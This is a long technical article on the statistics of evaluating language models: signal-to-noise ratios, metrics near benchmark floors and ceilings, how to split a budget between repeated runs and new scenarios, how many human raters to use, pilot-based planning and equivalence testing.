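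The ratio can also guide the choice of scenarios. The researchers ranked the subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and kept only the highest-ranked. With 16 subjects, the ratio was higher than for the full benchmark, and decision accuracy was 2.6% higher. On AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a language model, keeping six subjects raised decision accuracy by 5%. Decisions improved because the discarded subjects added more noise than signal.

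Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may also indicate faulty questions. In 20 of MMLU's 57 subjects, at least 5% of the questions had errors, and 10 of those subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven, and an overlap of ten or more roughly 8% of the time, so the ratio can't replace reading the questions.

Changing the metric had a much larger effect. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. Their metric, bits-per-byte, is the negative logarithm of that probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. It can register an improvement even when the model would still answer incorrectly.

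| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

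Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks. PIQA was an exception even though its signal-to-noise ratio doubled. The new metric was also sometimes worse for predicting a larger model's result from those of smaller models. On SQuAD, a reading test, the prediction error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

The largest gains were on maths and programming tasks that small models can hardly do, so they are mainly evidence about the floor. Bits-per-byte could also work at the ceiling, where one model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.98 and another 0.999. But it measures the probability a model gives to one particular answer, so a model that solves a programming task with different code may score poorly even if its solution is correct. The metric also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which a provider may not supply.

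### Partial credit, steps and time

Evaluators can score agents by the number of steps they complete. This helps a great deal near the floor but may do almost nothing near the ceiling. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and a model must complete all of them to pass. If one model completes each step 70% of the time and another 75%, their pass rates are 2.8% and 5.6%. Telling the models apart takes about 800 runs per model with pass/fail scoring but only 125 with step counts.

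If the two models instead complete each step 99.8% and 99.9% of the time, their pass rates are about 98% and 99%. Separating them takes about 2,365 runs with pass/fail scoring and 2,350 with step scoring. Nearly every run earns full credit, and a failed run usually fails on only one step, so counting steps adds almost no information. To help separate models near the ceiling, a finer measure has to vary among successful runs.

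Efficiency can separate models that pass every scenario. For example, two models might both pass all 100 scenarios, one with an average of 20 actions and the other with 18, and the difference might have a standard deviation of 6 across scenarios. With one run of each scenario, the gap of 2 actions is 3.3 standard errors. If runs were scored only as pass or fail, the models might stay tied no matter how many runs were added.

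ARC-AGI-3 scores models on the number of actions they use as well as on completion. People can solve all the games, and ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, so completion barely distinguishes Astra from people. Action counts do distinguish them, since Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median for only those people who finished the level.

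Another comparison covers only the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, so completion is equal. On these, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

A finer measure can easily track something other than the ability being tested. Action counts leave out how long a model thinks between moves, so a slow planner can beat a faster model that learns by trying things. Elapsed time depends partly on the provider's servers, and token counts depend partly on how concisely a model writes. In other tasks, fewer actions may be worse. For example, an agent that issues refunds can save a step by not checking the customer's identity. Before using efficiency to break a tie, an evaluator should decide whether users would care about the difference if they could see it.

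### More scenarios of the same kind

Adding scenarios usually improves precision more than adding runs, but only if the new scenarios provide new information. For example, a model that knows birds unusually well will do well on most bird questions, so the hundredth bird question adds little to an estimate of its general knowledge of animals.

The design effect used for replicates also describes this. Suppose that, after accounting for the models' overall ability, results on two questions from the same topic have a correlation of 0.2 and results on different topics are unrelated.

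| Topics | Questions per topic | Total questions | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 36 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |

With ten topics, 900 extra questions add only as much information as 12 independent questions, and no number of questions can provide more than 50 independent ones would. Asking one question on each of 100 topics provides twice as much information as asking 1,000 questions on ten topics.

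The inverse of the average correlation between all pairs of questions in a benchmark gives a limit that applies only if later questions come from the same topics. For the 1,000 questions on ten topics, the average correlation is about 0.02, so the limit is about 50. With 100 topics, the average correlation is about 0.002 and the limit is about 500. An author can therefore raise the limit by covering new topics.

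These small correlations are also hard to measure. The usual method subtracts each model's expected result on each question from its actual result, then correlates the remainders between questions. But the evaluator estimates each model's ability from the same questions, so its remainders sum to roughly zero, which lowers their average correlation by about 1/(n − 1) for n questions. With 200 questions, that error is 0.005, more than twice the 0.002 the evaluator would be trying to detect. Extrapolating from a small pilot to a benchmark of thousands of questions is therefore unreliable, even with a correction.

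Scenarios on a new topic don't help either if every model passes them. If models A and B score 98% and 99% on 100 scenarios and both always pass 100 new ones, their scores become 99% and 99.5%. The gap and its standard error both halve, so the evidence for a difference between the models is exactly as strong as before. The same is true of adding scenarios that both models always fail. Heineman and colleagues found that some benchmarks had a higher signal-to-noise ratio with a tenth of their questions, so size alone is a poor guide to how well a benchmark separates models.

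### What changing the test can break

Scores on a new test can't be compared directly with earlier scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes many news reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so the gap between the two models on the same harness was 55 points instead of 92.

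Even small changes cause this problem. ARC Prize rewrote its default prompt while testing Opus 4.8 but didn't retest six earlier models, since that would have cost about $40,000. Opus 4.8 then set a new record of 1.5%. With scores that low, an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from the prompt. Retesting even one or two of the earlier models would have given some idea.

New scenarios also bring new faults, as audits of SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath found. The risk is greatest for the hardest scenarios because few people can check their answers.

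The way authors choose harder scenarios can also bias the result. Many would write candidate scenarios, test them on a leading model and keep those it fails. Suppose two equally good models each always fail 100 of 1,000 candidates, with 50 failures in common. If the author keeps the 100 that the first model fails, that model scores 0% and the other scores 50%. Running the new benchmark 50 times would reproduce this 50-point gap, even though the models are equally good.

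Keeping every candidate that either model fails is fairer to those two, since both then score 33% on the 150 kept. But a third, equally good model will score higher if any of its failures lie outside the 150, because the author didn't use its failures to choose them. If some of the recorded failures were occasional slips, the first two models will also score higher on a rerun without having improved. Running each candidate several times before choosing reduces the effect of slips, but not the third model's advantage.

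ARC Prize avoided part of this problem by testing about 500 members of the public before the launch of ARC-AGI-3 to calibrate its difficulty. Selecting tasks this way doesn't put any model at a built-in disadvantage. Because people solved every game, a model's failures are also unlikely to come from impossible tasks. This approach is much harder to use for research mathematics or week-long software projects, because the few people who can do the work are expensive and testing them may take as long as the work itself.

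## When a replicate is worth its cost

Having an expert write and check a scenario, or having people try it out, can cost far more than running a model on it once. The choice between buying another run and another scenario depends on these costs as well as on the between-scenario variance b and the within-scenario variance w.

### When runs are the only expense

Suppose an evaluator has a large bank of unused scenarios and pays only for runs. If T runs are spread evenly over N scenarios, the variance of the score is

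Var(score) = b/N + w/T

The budget fixes T, so the evaluator can only choose N. A larger N is always better, so the best plan for a general score is one run on each of T scenarios. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues with 400 runs and b five times w, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each. Running 400 questions once each would lower it by a further 47%.

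Extra runs become useful again once every scenario has been used. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways of spending a budget on 200 MMLU questions. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to add questions until all 200 were in use, then add new wordings of the prompt. A plan with one prompt and one run per question stopped improving once all the questions were in use. New wordings are a better use of leftover runs than exact repeats because they also average out the effect of the prompt.

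If the evaluator cares only about the fixed set, one run of each scenario gives an unbiased score, but it doesn't show how far that score might be from the true value. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, propose repeating a random part of the set to estimate this error. They tested the idea on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, with five runs of each of 880 programming tasks, by estimating the average of all 4,400 runs from 1,100 of them. Their method takes one run of every task and a second run of 220 tasks. If the two runs rarely disagree, the unseen runs probably wouldn't change the score much, and the confidence interval can be narrower. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs picked at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The guarantee behind these intervals depends on choosing the 220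 tasks before seeing any results.

### Adding the price of a scenario

Now suppose that a new scenario costs S to write and check, and one run costs P. Each scenario with R runs costs S + R × P, so the budget pays for

N = Budget/(S + R × P)

scenarios. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

Var(score) = (b + w/R) × (S + R × P)/Budget

Multiplying out the two brackets gives four terms: bS, wP, R × bP and wS/R. Only the last two depend on R. One rises with R and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives the rule that Zhou and colleagues use:

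R* = √(wS/(bP))

More runs per scenario are worthwhile when scenarios are expensive, runs are cheap, or results vary a lot from run to run.

With a budget of $10,000, $200 per scenario, $2 per run, b = 0.15 and w = 0.05, R* is √(10/0.3), or about 5.8. The table also covers a comparison of two models on the same scenarios, assuming equal variances and a correlation of 0.9 between the models' success probabilities across scenarios. Each replicate in this comparison costs $4 because both models have to run.

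| Runs per scenario | Scenarios, one model | Standard error of score | Scenarios, two models | Standard error of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 6.4 points | 49 | 5.2 points |
| 2 | 49 | 6.0 points | 48 | 4.1 points |
| 6 | 47 | 5.8 points | 44 | 3.3 points |
| 13 | 44 | 5.9 points | 39 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 33 | 6.8 points | 25 | 3.6 points |

For a single model's score, six runs per scenario are best. Fifty are worse than one because they leave money for only 33 scenarios. Fifty would be best only if a scenario cost 7,500 times as much as a run, or $15,000 in this example. If each run were a long agent task costing $50, the optimal number of runs, R*, would be about 1.2, so one run per scenario would be enough.

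Any number of runs from two to 13 gives nearly the same precision. The two terms that depend on R add up to only 3.5 at six runs, 4.2 at three and 4.4 at 12, while the other two always add up to 30.1. Halving or doubling the number of runs from six therefore raises the standard error by just over 1%, so an evaluator doesn't need accurate prices or variances to get most of the benefit.

Zhou and colleagues found the same for their programming problems. Their five runs per problem are optimal if a problem costs about 88 times as much as a run. If problems cost ten times that, five runs make the interval only 1.3% wider than the optimal number would, and if they cost a tenth of that, 9% wider. The researchers also say that repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, which is where the formula gives an R* of exactly 1. But runs come in whole numbers, and by the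 same formula a second run of every problem is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about seven runs. Zhou and colleagues warn that real costs vary between problems and models, so the rule is a guide.

A paired comparison replaces b with d, the variance of the difference between the models' success probabilities. The run-to-run variance and the cost of a replicate both double, so their effects on R* cancel out. In the example, replacing b = 0.15 with d = 0.03 raises R* from 5.8 to 12.9. Fifty runs are now better than one, although 13 are better than 50. Pairing raises R* only if the correlation between the models is above 0.5, the value at which d equals b.

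### Why Google recommends more than ten raters

Google's advice on human ratings seems to contradict the rule for a budget spent only on runs. AI developers often ask people to label items, such as comments that may be toxic, and check models against those labels. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. Their budget covers only ratings, so the price of writing items can't explain the difference.

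The advice comes from simulations by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted a simulator to real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets. For each item, it generated the same number of responses from human raters and from each of two models. One model's response probabilities matched those of the human raters, while the other's included 10% to 40% random noise. They varied the number of items and the number of responses per item, and calculated how strongly a significance test would favour the better model.

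For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models gave reliable results with 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. Adding items was generally better when the score was the model's agreement with the majority vote, but adding raters was better when the score compared the full range of human opinion with the full range of the model's responses.

Suppose, for example, that people are evenly split on whether each comment is toxic. One model matches this split exactly, and another always answers "toxic". With one rating and one response per comment, both models agree with the rater half the time. Adding comments wouldn't separate them, because a single response can't show how opinion is divided. With ten ratings and ten responses per comment, the first model's share of "toxic" answers typically differs from the raters' share by about 18 percentage points,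 and the second model's differs by 50.

However, one run of each scenario estimates an average pass rate without bias, so Google's advice doesn't apply to an ordinary benchmark with an answer key, though it does apply to safety tests of whether a model's judgements reflect a divided public. Measures such as pass^k also need several runs of each scenario, because they depend on how results vary between runs of the same scenario. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) aims to reduce the largest error on any single item, which is a reason to repeat the items with the noisiest results.

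Other studies of human ratings confirm that the number of raters needed depends on the purpose. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures, and that up to 100 could be worthwhile on a fixed budget. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) raised one estimate from 40 raters to 100 by accounting for individual raters' habits. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies ranked systems more consistently when they rated each document once than when they rated half as many documents twice.

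The Google figures also rest on assumptions. Homan and colleagues had too few ratings of any one item to see how opinions on it were distributed, so they assumed a distribution. The simulated models were far apart, so 1,000 ratings shouldn't be expected to distinguish two models that differ by one percentage point.

### A procedure based on a small pilot

An evaluator can combine these results into five steps.

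1. Decide whether the claim is about the fixed set or about similar scenarios in general, and write down the smallest difference that would change a decision.
2. Run every scenario two or three times with each model, and keep the result of every run.
3. Count the scenarios with mixed outcomes and the scenarios on which the models consistently differ.
4. Estimate w for each model, and b for a single score or d for a comparison.
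5. Work out what it would cost to reach the required precision with more runs, new scenarios or both, and choose the cheapest option or stop.

The counts in step 3 often point to the answer before any calculation.

| Pilot result | Likely next step |
|---|---|
| Both models pass almost everything on every run | Stop, or write harder scenarios |
| Many mixed outcomes but few consistent differences | Add runs |
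| Several scenarios that one model always passes and the other always fails | Add scenarios if the claim is general |
| Scenarios that both models always fail | Read them and check for faults |

With two runs per scenario, the estimate of w is half the share of scenarios with mixed outcomes. Such estimates are rough. The repetition limits that Zhou and colleagues estimated from two runs were off by about 0.26 on average, a large error when the typical limit is only 1.34. It is safer to plan for the pessimistic end of the estimate. *PainterBench* (2026), a drawing test for language models, used a pilot of 30 drawings to decide how many people should rate each drawing for creativity. The central estimate implied about seven raters, but the researchers used 12, the number implied by the lower end of its interval.

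Evaluators can sometimes run the pilot on a cheaper model. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) examined how many prompt wordings they needed to estimate a model's average score to within one point. On three benchmarks, the number needed for a small Llama model was a safe upper estimate for a larger one. But both models came from the same family, and a weaker model is a poor guide to a saturated benchmark if it scores well below the ceiling.

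To illustrate the procedure, suppose an unsaturated set has 100 scenarios and the same prices as before. A company will switch from model G to model H only if H is at least five points better. In a pilot that runs each model twice on each scenario, G scores 62% and H scores 66%. On 70 scenarios, all four runs have the same result. On six, one model passes both runs and the other fails both. On the remaining 24, at least one model passes one run and fails the other.

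G has mixed outcomes on 16 scenarios and H on 14, so their within-scenario variances are 0.08 and 0.07. The differences between the two models' pass rates have a variance of 0.104 across scenarios. Subtracting half of 0.15, the part due to run-to-run variation, leaves a d of about 0.03. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, the company has these options:

| Claim | Plan | Total cost |
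|---|---|---|
| These 100 scenarios | 5 runs of each | $2,000 |
| Similar scenarios in general | About 62 runs of each | About $25,000 |
| Similar scenarios in general | 22 new scenarios, 16 runs of all 122 | About $12,000 |

If the company only cares about these scenarios, three more runs of each will be enough. For a general claim, writing 22 new scenarios costs half as much as relying on runs alone. It is also safer, because if d is really above 0.032, no number of runs on the original 100 scenarios will support that claim. The true value could be that high, since the estimate of d depends on just 12 scenarios (the six with opposite results and six on which both models had mixed outcomes) and its standard error is almost as large as the estimate.

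The saturated set also has 100 scenarios, and this time the pilot has three runs of each. Models J and K both pass every run on 94 scenarios and fail every run on one. J fails one of its three runs on each of three other scenarios, and K does the same on each of the remaining two. Their scores are 98.0% and 98.3%. Somebody should read the scenario that both models always fail, but it can't explain a difference between them.

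If only a three-point difference would change the decision, the evaluator can stop. The gap on this set is 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.7, so a true gap of three points is very unlikely. If a one-point difference matters and the claim is about this set, about 14 runs of each scenario would be enough and would cost $5,600. But if the evaluator wants to know which model is better at harder work, they should spend the money on harder scenarios, because 94 of the scenarios in this set give almost no information about that.

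### Repeating only the informative scenarios

After a pilot like this, rerunning only the scenarios with failures or mixed outcomes can save a lot of money. But the results will be biased if the evaluator uses the same runs to choose the scenarios and to calculate the score.

Suppose a model has a 99% chance of passing each of 100 scenarios. When the evaluator runs each scenario once, the model fails about one. The evaluator reruns that scenario ten times and averages all 11 results, which gives a pass rate of about 90% on that scenario and an overall score of about 99.9%. The measured failure rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. The extra runs corrected an unlucky failure, but they couldn't reveal lucky passes because the evaluator didn't rerun the scenarios the model had passed.

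To avoid this, the evaluator can use the pilot only to sort the scenarios, then calculate the score from fresh runs of both groups. Suppose the pilot finds ten contested scenarios and 90 quiet ones. The evaluator runs each contested scenario 20 more times and each quiet one twice more, for 380 runs in total, and weights the two groups by their size:

Score = 0.1 × contested pass rate + 0.9 × quiet pass rate

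If the model passes the contested scenarios half the time and the quiet ones 99.5% of the time, the standard error for the fixed set is 0.6 points. Spreading runs evenly over all 100 scenarios would take about 845 runs to reach the same standard error. The weighting matters because the contested scenarios get far more than their share of the runs.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, describes a more general version called Neyman allocation. The evaluator first runs every question a few times, then divides the remaining runs in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's results. But if a question's initial runs all give the same result, its estimated standard deviation is zero and it gets no more runs. A model with a 90% chance of passing a question would pass all three of three initial runs 73% of the time, so this rule would overlook many uncertain questions.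 The evaluator can prevent this by giving every question at least one or two additional runs.

The sorting can also be unreliable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines the difficulty labels that developers give training problems after a few attempts, and finds that adding one attempt often makes the labels less reproducible, partly because of rounding. If "hard" means a pass rate of at most 20%, a problem tested with four runs must fail all of them to qualify, but with five runs it can pass one. An evaluator publishing a list of contested scenarios should check that a second pilot would produce a similar list.

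Software can also stop repeating a scenario partway through a test. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops once the uncertainty interval is narrow enough. This rule doesn't depend on whether a difference has become significant, which matters because evaluators who stop at the first significant result will find too many false differences. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten planned runs of each, optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, and the scores changed by 0.6 percentage points on average.

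The target interval in those tests was about 2.5 points on each side, which is too wide to separate 98% from 99%. Pilditch also warns that the intervals may be too narrow near 0% and 100%. The tool has a safeguard that delays stopping when a model passes less than 1% of the time, to avoid missing rare successes. Near the ceiling, the rare events are failures, and an evaluator looking for them could apply the same safeguard by scoring a failure as 1 and a pass as 0.

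### Showing that two models are equivalent

A test that finds no significant difference between two models doesn't show that they are equivalent, since a small test can miss even large differences. To support a claim of equivalence, the evaluator has to choose a margin in advance and show that the true difference lies within it. The usual method, two one-sided tests, checks separately that neither model is ahead by more than the margin. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

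Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Response drift across frontier large language models*. In their study, 47 people rated how far ten models' answers departed from expert answers to 62 questions, and eight of the models had very similar scores. All 28 pairs of these eight models were equivalent with a margin of five points, and 24 were equivalent with a margin of three. The largest gaps among the eight were 2.9 points, which is so close to three that a test can hardly show they are smaller.

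On the saturated set, the 90% interval for model K's score minus model J's is −0.9 to 1.6 points. This assumes that both models always pass the 94 scenarios with perfect records, although by the rule of three each could still fail about 1% of runs on them. Widening the interval by a point at each end would still keep it within a three-point margin, so the pilot is enough to call the models equivalent on this set.

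Replicates are very useful for this kind of claim because they can narrow the interval for a fixed set of scenarios as far as the budget allows. If J and K are equally good, about 15 runs of each scenario would give an 80% chance of showing that they are within one point of each other. The same runs wouldn't show that the models are equivalent on new scenarios. Even if none of the 100 scenarios consistently separates the models, up to 3% of similar scenarios could be ones that J always fails and K always passes.

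A margin set in percentage points can also be too loose near the ceiling. With a margin of two points, a model that passes 98% of the time counts as equivalent to one that passes 99.9%, although it fails 20 times as often. If users care about failures, the evaluator should set the margin as a ratio of failure rates, for example that neither model fails more than one and a half times as often as the other. This is much harder to show, because a saturated benchmark produces very few failures.
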